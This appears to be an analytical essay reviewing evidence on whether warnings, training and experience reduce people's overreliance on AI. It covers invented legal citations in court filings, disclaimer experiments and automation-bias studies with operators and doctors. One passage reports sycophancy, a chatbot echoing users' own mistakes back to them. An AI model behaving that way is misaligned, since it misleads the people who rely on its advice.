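A court writes about an invented citation only when a lawyer used AI to draft a filing, the AI invented a citation, the lawyer missed it, someone else caught it, and a judge thought it worth discussing. The number of such rulings rises if any of these becomes more common, but only the lawyer's failure to catch the error bears on whether awareness of AI errors reduces overreliance.

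AI use has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms, used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. These figures understate the growth, because they count someone who asked a chatbot one question the same as someone who had it draft every brief.

Detection has probably improved too. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opposing lawyers often find the fakes and judges sometimes do. Both now know what to look for. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the rise, and asks why people haven't since identified large numbers of cases from 2023 and 2024. But better detection mostly catches fakes in new filings. Few people have reason to reread a brief from a lawsuit that ended two years ago, and if nobody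 noticed a fake at the time, there was no ruling about it for Charlotin to find.

Nobody appears to have estimated how many invented citations lawyers file per AI-assisted brief, or per lawyer who uses AI. The available figures allow only a crude comparison between growth in AI use and growth in cases. ChatGPT's weekly users grew about twelvefold between the 2023 and 2025 fiscal years, from roughly 40 million to 490 million, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026). US cases of lawyers filing invented citations grew about fiftyfold between 2023 and 2025. This would mean the rate had worsened if lawyers had adopted AI as quickly as everyone else and courts had always caught the same share of fakes, but either assumption could be wrong.

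Known cases of invented citations are rare relative to the number of lawsuits. The UIC Law Library mentions more than 220 federal cases from the first quarter of 2026, and Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* puts the number of pending federal civil cases in 2025 at 633,000. That is about one known case for every 2,900 pending civil cases. Charlotin, who knows the data best, told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered".

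Without the missing figures, the database can't show how often lawyers fix invented citations before filing. Suppose that American lawyers draft 100,000 filings with AI in a year, and 10,000 of those drafts contain an invented citation. Court decisions mention 400 of them, and the database records those 400. If courts catch half of the fakes that lawyers file, lawyers filed 800 bad drafts and fixed the other 92%. If courts catch only one in twenty, lawyers filed 8,000 and fixed 20%.

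Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves avoids part of this difficulty, because both groups use similar tools and file in many of the same courts. Fines and training are aimed mainly at lawyers. If they had made lawyers much more careful, lawyers' share of the cases should have shrunk, but it barely changed. In October 2025, Pfefferkorn's download contained 114 cases involving lawyers and 160 involving self-represented people, so lawyers accounted for 42% of the two groups combined. A year later, their share was 40% in Vaquill's figures.

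This is weak evidence against a large effect. Lawyers may have become more careful while also adopting AI faster, and the two changes could have canceled out. People who represent themselves may also have learned from the same news stories. *The New Pro Se* (2026), which analyzes 2.8 million federal civil filings, flags complaints by self-represented people that AI appears to have written. Applying the same method to lawyers' briefs would show how fast AI drafting has spread in each group.

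### The fall in 2026

The number of logged cases has recently started to fall. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from roughly the first half of the fourth. Someone who expects awareness to reduce overreliance could take this decline as a sign that lawyers have learned to check.

Some of the fall may not be real, because Charlotin finds many cases months after the decision, so his counts for the latest quarters are the least complete. He attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools. If he is right, lawyers may be checking no more than before but receiving fewer invented citations.

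Evidence on whether newer models invent fewer citations is mixed. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT's default free model. The share of invented citations fell from about 25% in early versions to 1.2% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones. But Gubailovsky reports in the Russian magazine TechInsider that a more recent Stanford study found the newest models almost never invent references.

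The results for older models show that the tools became less likely to invent any given citation between 2023 and 2025, yet cases involving lawyers rose from 4 to 207. More use, better detection or less checking must have outweighed the improvement, but the first two could explain the rise even if lawyers checked as much as before.

Researchers could settle much of this by auditing random samples of lawyers' briefs from each year since 2022. They would look up every citation, including those that no opponent or judge questioned. Software could do most of the searching, since an AI agent that Liu and colleagues tested caught all of the non-existent citations they had planted in real briefs. Comparing the share of citations that are fake with the share that year's tools invent would give a rough rate of checking. If the tools invented 5% of citations and 0.5% of the citations in AI-drafted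 briefs were fake, lawyers would be removing about nine fakes out of ten.

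## Does telling people that an AI can be wrong change their reliance?

Telling people that an AI makes mistakes sometimes leads them to accept fewer of its wrong answers, but the effect varies a lot between experiments. It seems largest when people can easily spot the mistakes by checking.

Experiments can isolate the effect of awareness, as the court record could not, because researchers decide at random who reads a warning.

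### Warnings in a simulated diagnosis task

The best evidence for the prediction comes from three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Participants pretended to be doctors and diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which color was more common. A simulated AI suggested a diagnosis for each of 60 pictures. It was wrong on ten of them, always those in which one particular color had a narrow 60% majority. Participants could get these right just by looking, and in the third experiment, people who worked without the AI got only 4% of them wrong.

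The first experiment had 175 university students. One group read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong", a second group read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. The first group accepted 13% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 20% in the second group and 29% in the third. All three groups accepted 98% to 99% of its correct diagnoses.

The difference between 13% and 20% was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that stating an error rate works better than stating an accuracy rate. The difference between 13% and 29% was significant only in the second half of the AI's errors, because the uninformed group followed the AI more as the task went on while the warned group stayed cautious. Afterward, the uninformed students estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time. Their estimate was closer to the true rate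 of 17% than the other groups' estimates, yet they had followed the AI's wrong advice most often.

The second experiment used a vaguer warning. Before they started, 100 of the 198 online participants read that AI systems are "not infallible" and "can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The warned participants accepted 17% of the wrong diagnoses, while the others accepted about 30%. Again, the warning barely affected how often they accepted correct ones.

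The third experiment repeated the second with 243 new participants, including the group that worked without the AI. The warned participants accepted 32% of the wrong diagnoses and the unwarned participants 35%, a difference that was not significant. Participants who worked without the AI made errors on 4% of the same pictures, so the warning prevented only about a tenth of the errors that the AI caused. Across the second and third experiments, which used the same warning, participants accepted 24% of the wrong diagnoses with the warning and 32% without it.

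The researchers also tested whether people kept making the AI's mistake without its help, by switching it off and asking them to diagnose 25 more pictures. On the kind of picture the AI had always got wrong, warned participants made errors 7%, 14% and 15% of the time in the three experiments, compared with 19%, 28% and 24% for unwarned participants. The difference was in the same direction each time, but it was not significant in the third experiment. Vicente and Matute still present that experiment as a replication of the protective effect, because the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI, while the warned group did not. That is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the warned and unwarned groups.

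This task was unusually favorable to warnings, because participants could see at a glance whether the AI was right. For the same reason, it was a poor test of whether warnings make people reject good advice. Most people can't see for themselves whether a chatbot's answer about a drug or a court case is right.

### Disclaimers on a chatbot's answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a disclaimer on harder questions. They asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two glass jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then answered again. On the logic questions, the researchers made the advice right half the time.

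A quarter of the participants saw a disclaimer at the end of every piece of advice: "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". The disclaimer also said that the chatbot might not know the full context. On the logic questions, these participants followed 44% of the wrong advice that contradicted their first answer, compared with 56% for participants who saw no disclaimer. They also followed slightly more of the right advice, 71% compared with 66%.

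The strong form of the prediction requires this pattern. To measure it, Bo and colleagues divided the share of right advice that people followed by the share of wrong advice they followed. A ratio of 1 means people follow right and wrong advice equally often. The disclaimer raised the ratio from 1.17 to 1.62.

It did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars. The researchers also tried two more elaborate measures: highlighting words the model was unsure of, and leaving out the final answer so that participants had to work it out from the reasoning. On the logic questions, these cut the share of wrong advice people followed to 38% and 37%, respectively. The share of right advice they followed also fell, to 52% and 58%, but the study was too small to rule out chance as the cause of this second fall. The researchers concluded that such measures generally reduce overreliance without making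 reliance more appropriate.

The disclaimer's success on the logic questions is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. It was the only clear improvement among several comparisons, it was barely statistically significant, and it came from two questions. The disclaimer told participants to verify the advice, but the researchers asked them not to consult outside sources, so they could only think again. That may explain the difference between the tasks, because rereading a logic question can reveal a flaw in an argument, while looking at a jar for longer doesn't reveal how many jellybeans are hidden in the middle.

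In this trial, the disclaimer changed behavior on the logic questions, and did so more usefully than the elaborate measures. That makes it strange for Blanchard and colleagues to call the trial the most direct evidence so far that warnings change awareness more readily than behavior.

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (2026) describes a trial of the notice that ChatGPT displays. 186 fourth-year medical students read three patient cases and chose between two diagnoses. They then saw feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, arguing for the other diagnosis. Half also saw a prominent notice reading "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." According to Blanchard and colleagues, the notice did not change how often students took the advice.

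The researchers wrote the cases to make either diagnosis plausible. The trial therefore measured whether the notice made students less willing to take advice in general, not whether it helped them reject wrong advice. Many of the students had probably already seen the notice in ChatGPT, so those who weren't shown it during the trial may still have known what it said.

Disclaimers might even make people more confident in an AI, if they take the admission of fallibility as a sign of honesty. Todkar (2026) argues this in *The Transparency Trap*, based on a survey in which 52 people rated short passages about medicine, finance and AI. One respondent said that a disclaimer increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations.

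The idea is plausible, but the survey barely supports it. Respondents trusted the passages about AI slightly less than those about medicine, and the position of the disclaimer had no significant effect on how much they said it had influenced them. That measure is also doubtful, because people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence on them at 3.12 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, almost as high as the 3.26 from people who saw one in a banner at the top. The survey did not test whether anyone accepted a wrong answer.

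### An instruction to stay skeptical

An instruction to be skeptical made almost no difference in *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), even though it was fuller than a one-sentence warning. The four experiments, two in a laboratory at Paderborn University in Germany and two online, had 131 participants in total. Some sorted geometric shapes into two types, using a rule they had to work out from examples. Others judged whether images were real or AI-generated. Everyone first sorted 216 images alone, then sorted them again on a later day with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at the start and end, but as little as 45% of the time in the middle.

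All participants read that the AI was very good at the task but might make some errors. The skeptical group also read that some errors could be obvious to humans, and that human intuition was a useful guide to the less obvious ones. Participants in this group were told to use the advice but to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

The skeptical group accepted 44.2% of the wrong advice, compared with 46.0% in the other group. For right advice, the figures were 85.1% and 85.9%. The groups were just as close when the advice contradicted the answer a participant had given alone. In a more detailed analysis, the skeptical group benefited slightly less from right advice and showed no clear reduction in harm from wrong advice.

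Both groups knew that the AI made errors, so the experiments compared a strong warning with a mild one rather than with no warning. Peters and Scharlau suggest that their instruction may have failed because participants received it only before they started. They contrast it with a disclaimer that stayed in view throughout the interaction and reduced overreliance in a study by Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024). But Vicente and Matute also showed their warnings only once, and the warned groups did better in two of their three experiments.

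Percentages in the table can be compared only within a row, because the tasks differed and Bo and colleagues counted only advice that differed from a participant's first answer. For the jars, "accepted" means that participants moved their estimates more than halfway toward the AI's.

| Experiment | What the warned group read | Wrong advice accepted, without and with the warning | Right advice accepted, without and with the warning |
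|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, first | The AI is wrong 20% of the time | 29%, 13% | 99%, 98% |
| Vicente and Matute, second | AI is not infallible | 30%, 17% | 99%, 99% |
| Vicente and Matute, third | AI is not infallible | 35%, 32% | 99%, 99% |
| Bo and colleagues, logic | Remember to verify this | 56%, 44% | 66%, 71% |
| Bo and colleagues, jars | Remember to verify this | 61%, 53% | 80%, 74% |
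| Peters and Scharlau | Stay cautious (both groups read that the AI may err) | 46%, 44% | 86%, 85% |

People accepted wrong advice less often with the warning in every row. In the last three rows, where the warnings don't mention verifying logic, the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

### General and specific warnings

All of these warnings were general, including the one that stated a 20% error rate. They gave people a reason to doubt the AI but didn't help them decide which answers to doubt. A specific warning links the errors to something people can recognize, such as a type of question.

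Suppose a chatbot gives someone 100 answers, 20 of which are wrong. After a general warning, the user becomes more suspicious and rejects 25 answers at random, because they can't tell which are wrong. On average, 5 of those 25 would be wrong. If the warning instead says that the chatbot is bad at dates, the user rejects the 25 answers that contain dates, 15 of which are wrong.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
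|---|---|---|
| No warning | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 |
| General warning | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 |
| Specific warning | 70 of 80 | 5 of 20 |

Both warnings make the user doubt 25 answers, but with the specific one the user rejects three times as many wrong answers and half as many right ones. If users check the answers they doubt instead of rejecting them, they lose no right answers. They then make five checks for every error they find with the general warning, and fewer than two with the specific one.

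Unlike the user with the general warning, real users can often tell that something is wrong once they look. When they can, a general warning can be enough. This may be why general warnings helped most when participants could rely on their own eyes, helped a fair amount on logic questions, and helped little with estimates of jellybeans in jars. The Paderborn results fit this explanation less well, because the skeptical instruction seemed to help people who sorted shapes in the laboratory but to hurt those who did the same task online.

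When people can't tell which answers are wrong, general distrust tends to protect them from bad advice but also makes them benefit less from good advice. In the Paderborn experiments, participants who reported more distrust lost less from wrong advice but also gained less from right advice. Vicente and Matute describe a similar problem in a study by Gaba and colleagues, in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was in fact fair.

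General distrust of AI may also give people no protection from its false claims. Blanchard and colleagues summarize an experiment by Spearing and colleagues (2025), who tried to discredit AI as a source before participants read AI-written misinformation. Participants came to trust AI less in general, but the false claims influenced their reasoning just as much. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, by contrast, a warning lowered people's ratings of hallucinated content.

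### Telling people where an AI is weak

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared a general message with specific ones. They asked 272 Americans to predict whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year from a few facts, such as age, education and occupation. Four groups also saw an AI's predictions, which were right for 32 of the 40 people in the main task. One of these groups saw only the predictions. Another also read, before starting, that "The AI teammate's suggestion is correct 80% of the time".

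For each prediction, one of the other two groups saw how confident the AI was, and the other saw how accurate it was for similar people, such as 82.5%. These figures were below average for four of the AI's eight wrong predictions, correctly indicating a higher risk of error, but were misleadingly high for the other four.

The general message raised people's odds of following the AI by about 30% for both right and wrong predictions, although the increase for wrong ones was not statistically significant. In the first experiment by Vicente and Matute, people who read that an AI was 80% correct followed somewhat fewer of its wrong suggestions than people who read nothing. The same accuracy figure can make an AI seem better or worse than people had assumed, so publishing it won't necessarily make anyone more careful.

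The figures for individual predictions made people more selective. Seeing the AI's accuracy for similar people more than doubled participants' odds of following a right prediction. Their odds of following a wrong prediction fell by about 45% when the accuracy shown was low, but rose by about 88% when it was misleadingly high. Someone who would otherwise have followed 75% of wrong predictions would therefore follow 62% of those shown with a low figure and 85% of those shown with a high one.

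Across all eight errors, these effects roughly canceled out, and people did not follow significantly fewer wrong predictions. They still did better overall because they followed more of the right ones. Participants who saw the AI's confidence got 82.5% of their answers right, compared with 81.5% for those who saw its accuracy for similar people, 79.0% for those who saw only its predictions, and 78.0% for those who had no AI.

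These participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, so the study did not test the effect of information alone. The feedback probably helped them learn how much to rely on the figures. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted to the quality of an AI's advice only when they received such feedback.

Plain descriptions of an AI's weak points may work as well as numbers. Blanchard and colleagues report that in a study by Cabrera and colleagues (2023), short descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people detect its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. Blanchard and colleagues consider such specific information more promising than general warnings, but say there is still little evidence. None of the studies they reviewed compared how carefully people check an AI's answers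 on risky and less risky subjects.

Specific warnings, unlike general ones, may lead people to relax about everything the warning leaves out. This happened with the participants who followed more wrong predictions when the figures were high. Lawyers who distrusted ChatGPT but not legal research products may have made the same mistake. Whoever writes a specific warning also has to know where the tool fails, and that can change with every new model.

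### Teaching people about AI

Lessons can cover more than a one-line warning, including how language models work and why they produce false information. The evidence is mixed on whether such lessons lead people to rely on AI more appropriately.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI-literacy lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites a 2025 study titled *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. These results could both be true, because managing chatbot use well, for example by deciding when and what to ask, is a broader skill than rejecting wrong answers.

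Lessons can also make people feel more knowledgeable without any evidence that they catch more errors. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people role-played a language model being trained, while 133 others formed a control group. Afterward, the first group rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for the control group. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, possibly because both had learned about AI's limitations. The higher self-ratings are not necessarily good news, since the Rutgers survey found that frequent AI users already tend to overrate what they know.

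*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) measured performance directly. Participants ranked items in a survival exercise, discussed their ranking with an AI assistant, then ranked the items again. An AI-literacy lesson had no significant effect on the accuracy of their final rankings. The only significant predictor was the accuracy of their first rankings.

The assistant's advice was worse when it repeated more of a participant's own mistakes. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. It is hard to teach people to catch this kind of error because they already believe the wrong answer. Teaching them to be suspicious when the AI surprises them would not help.

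### Seeing the same warning every day

Most of these experiments lasted minutes. For example, the online participants in Vicente and Matute's second and third experiments took about 15 minutes. Regular ChatGPT users see the same notice for months or years, under both right and wrong answers.

Research on computer security warnings has found that people tend to stop noticing warnings they see repeatedly, especially when nothing bad follows. Bo and colleagues caution that their disclaimer might lose its effect in the same way. They suggest that disclaimers may work best for new or occasional users, or when they appear only if the risk of error is high.

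The closest thing to a test with AI is *Safety Nudges* (2026), in which people saw warnings while using real chatbots over successive weeks. The warnings depended on the conversation, so the study did not test one fixed notice. The researchers also could not tell whether differences between weeks came from the warnings, from changes in what people asked, or from participants' growing awareness that the study was about chatbot risks. They recommend limiting redundant warnings and concentrating on the most consequential risks.

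A better test would randomly assign regular users to see a fixed notice, a notice that appears only on risky answers, or no notice, and then plant errors in the answers after a day, a month and six months. If the fixed notice reduced acceptance of planted errors on the first day but not after six months, a short experiment would be poor evidence of how it affects the people who see it most.

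## Do trained operators keep checking automation that has failed them?

Operators who have seen an automated system fail usually check it more carefully afterward than operators who have only heard that it can fail. But they tend to be more careful only about the kind of failure they saw, and some people still miss an error after looking at all the evidence of it.

Psychologists learned this mostly by studying people who supervise automation in cockpits and control rooms. These operators have advantages that participants in the warning experiments lacked: much longer training, instruments that let them verify what the automation reports, and a job that includes catching its failures.

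### A simulated spacecraft

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran a series of experiments on a computer simulation called AutoCAMS, in which one person looks after a spacecraft's life support system. The system automatically keeps the cabin's oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within range until there is a fault, such as a leaking valve or a broken sensor. An automated aid then turns on an alarm and displays a diagnosis and a recommended repair. The operator can check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the last few minutes, each of which disappears after 10 seconds. Meanwhile, the operator has to record a reading every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appears.

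The aid can lead to the same two kinds of error as Word's checker. An operator makes an omission error by missing a leaking valve because the alarm stayed off, and a commission error by ordering the wrong repair on the aid's advice.

Complacency means monitoring the system less than the aid's known failure rate warrants, for example by hardly looking at the tank levels while the alarm is off. Automation bias means relying on the aid's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, for example by accepting its diagnosis without opening the graphs. The two overlap a great deal in this task, because an operator who has stopped looking has only the aid's output to rely on.

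### Why practice is not enough

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, and their conclusions count against the prediction. They found both problems in experts as well as beginners. They concluded that complacency "cannot be overcome with simple practice" and that automation bias, which they found in teams as well as individuals, "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

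They attribute complacency more to attention than to belief. It appears when people have several things to do at once, and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. In the simulation, the operator has to record a reading every minute and nobody else will do it, whereas the aid nearly always catches a leaking valve. A busy operator therefore attends to the reading. This operator may already know exactly how often the aid fails, so telling them again would not help much.

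Practice can make people check less. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, describe a loop in which correct advice from an automated aid raises an operator's trust, so the operator puts less effort into checking. Usually nothing bad happens, which encourages the operator to check even less. They expected a failure of the aid to start an opposite loop and to have a stronger effect than any single success.

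*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tail. When an automated aid was right, it helped pilots make many more correct decisions. When it was wrong, they did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed its advice even though the aircraft's movement contradicted it. The effect was stronger with an aid that recommended what to do than with one that only reported where the ice was.

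### Being told and having seen

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether seeing failures works better than hearing about them. They recruited 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, and spent four hours teaching them to find and manage faults by hand. On another day, they taught the students to use a diagnostic aid, warned all of them that it might fail, and told them to cross-check it.

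The aid then worked perfectly throughout training for half of the students and missed two of ten faults for the other half. The researchers made sure these latter students noticed the misses by having them record every fault and giving them feedback after each 20-minute unit.

All the students then supervised the spacecraft for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

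| | Only told that the aid might fail | Told, and had seen it miss faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings opened before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

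Most of the students who had only been warned missed the tenth fault, although they had the skill and instruments to find it. Three faults later, they did almost as well as the others, apparently because they had learned more from one real failure than from the warning.

Students who had seen missed alarms verified the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others did, and accepted the wrong one about as often. Bahner and colleagues had predicted this, and they see some good in it because it means that operators can distinguish between a device's functions and trust each according to its record. All of the aid's diagnoses in training had been right, so the students' trust in them fit the evidence. But the students had been warned about failures in general, and most still failed to catch the kind they had not yet seen.

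Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that trainees who had seen an automated diagnostic aid give false diagnoses later cross-checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only been told about failures. However, the trainees who had seen false diagnoses did not look at the system any more often while the aid was reporting no fault.

If people learn about chatbots in the same way, a lawyer who has been caught out by an invented case will start checking that cases exist, but may still accept a false summary of a real one. News stories could also teach people to check only for certain errors, since most of them are about a few striking kinds.

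### What one wrong diagnosis teaches

Reichenbach and colleagues used a larger group to study how long the lesson lasts. They trained 88 engineering students over two days and admitted only those who passed a 45-minute skills test. They told all of them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always cross-check its diagnoses. Half then received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid gave every student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before a wrong one at the end.

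Of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail, 9 (20%) accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 (5%) who had seen it fail. This is the best evidence in these experiments that seeing an aid fail can prevent a later error, but it depends on very few people. If 8 and 3 students had accepted the diagnosis instead of 9 and 2, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

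After the early failure, students' trust in the aid dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not fall back in the same way, so a researcher who asked only about trust would have wrongly concluded that the lesson was wearing off. Over the whole session, these students opened 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for students who had not seen a failure.

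It is less clear whether the protection lasts. Both students who were fooled a second time had seen 20 correct diagnoses since the first failure, and none of the 22 who had seen only 5 were fooled. That could be an early sign that the protection fades, or it could be chance. Among students with no earlier failure, the pattern was reversed, with six fooled after 5 correct diagnoses and three after 20.

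### People who check and still miss the error

Five of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The researchers stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked what the readings had been. Four of the five could not recall them correctly, and three of those said a nitrogen flow had been normal when it was much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway, and he could not clearly explain why. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only 4 could not recall what they had seen.

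Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The students kept opening the right graphs, as they had been trained to, but no longer paid attention to what the graphs showed.

In an earlier experiment with 56 students, reported by Manzey and colleagues, the same thing happened more often. Up to half of the students who worked with an aid (18 people) accepted its first wrong diagnosis, and 11 of the 18 had opened all the readings needed to check it. Students who caught the error spent much longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it spent the same few seconds as before.

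These students completed the third of the five links by checking, but failed at the fourth. This matters for any rule that requires people to verify AI output, because a log would record that all 11 students had verified the diagnosis.

Students skipped checks mainly when checking took a lot of work. For simple faults, they opened nearly all the readings they needed. To verify the most complex diagnoses, they also had to change something in the system and watch what happened. They often skipped this step, especially when the aid would carry out the whole repair for them.

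### Is it true that training cannot prevent automation bias?

Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion is too strong if it means that training never reduces automation bias. In the experiment with 88 students, which Manzey co-authored the same year, one early failure cut commission errors from nine to two. The conclusion is easier to defend if it means that no training removes the bias completely. Some students in nearly every group made errors despite hours of practice and a recent warning that the aid could fail.

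These experiments also don't show that warnings have no effect, because the researchers warned everyone. Nobody knows how many more students would have accepted the wrong diagnoses without a warning. The experiments compared people who were only warned with people who were warned and then saw the errors for themselves, so they show only that seeing errors adds something to a warning.

The samples are a more obvious problem. The 80% and 18% in the first experiment are probably 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11. All the participants were engineering students at one university, and missing a leak would not have harmed anyone. Professional operators have more at stake, which might make them more careful, but they also work with automation for years instead of hours, which might make them less careful.

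Failures were also far more common than in most real control rooms. The aid failed on 3 of 14 faults in the first experiment, often enough to keep an operator suspicious. When failures are months apart, operators have much more time to relax, and it is unknown whether a lesson learned in training lasts that long.

Finally, the students could recognize each failure soon after it happened. In the simulation, a wrong repair leaves the alarm red, and the operator has to control the system by hand until the right repair is finished. Few professionals get feedback this quick and unmistakable, and doctors often get none.

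### Doctors with AI

Recent studies of doctors using AI suggest that experience reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

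| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so a test using only correct suggestions would have shown little benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still misread more than half of the mammograms. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a smaller simulation with 20 radiology residents, also found that more advanced training was strongly protective.

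A randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as conventional sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

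Physicians who saw the faulty recommendations averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76% of cases, compared with 91%. These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians with faulty advice were right in about 62% of the three cases where the advice was wrong.

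The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to wrong advice. It had no group of untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether the training helped. It also had no group without AI, so it cannot separate two effects that make up the 14-point difference. Faulty recommendations may have misled physicians, who also missed out on the correct advice that the other group received. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in another simulation, with 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below what people achieved without AI. At least part of the loss in Pakistan therefore probably came from physicians being misled.

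Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, came closer to testing whether doctors learn from an AI's failures. They asked 105 physicians to treat 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labeled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians learned right after each decision whether the patient had recovered.

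The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "high" patients and 56% of the "low" ones. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for "high" patients and 51 for "low" ones, though the correct rating for both was 50. In a second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received it. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 68 for "high" patients and 47 for "low" ones.

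These physicians had as much feedback as the students in the spacecraft simulation, but it was much harder to interpret. The alarm stays red after a wrong repair, but a "high" patient's failure to recover doesn't prove the label wrong, because some patients would fail to recover even if it were right. To discover the error, the physicians had to compare recovery rates across both labels, with and without the drug. Their own treatment decisions made this harder. In the first experiment, they treated on average about 27 of the 30 "high" patients and 17 of the 30 "low" ones, so they would have seen roughly 19 treated "high" patients recover and 12 treated "low" ones. Anyone who counted recoveries instead of calculating rates would have thought the AI was right. The physicians also left only about three "high" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients did without the drug.

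Nobody had told these physicians that the AI might be wrong, and they knew nothing else about the disease. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI could have been sensible in that position, since doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The participants were also recruited online and described themselves as doctors. Even so, the experiments are a reason not to assume that people will discover an AI's faults if they work with it for long enough.

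Doctors can be good at catching AI errors when they have a clear record to check the output against. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), a randomized trial of a medical model called AMIE, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. The researchers found that cardiologists overseeing the model usually identified its hallucinations, and that doctor and model together made fewer errors overall. In one case, AMIE described a heart muscle abnormality that the patient's scan report did not mention, an error a cardiologist could catch by reading the report. Many of the hallucinations were mild, and the 6.5% excludes any the cardiologists missed.

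*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of medical experts assessing tissue samples, also found a low rate of harmful deference. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), an expert who had been right switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice. The rate was the same under time pressure, although the mistakes seemed to be larger. But the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, so experts who had the right answer and received bad advice must have given in more than 7% of the time. Experts rarely changed their answers, and when they did, they switched from right to wrong more often (38 times) than from wrong to right (29 times).

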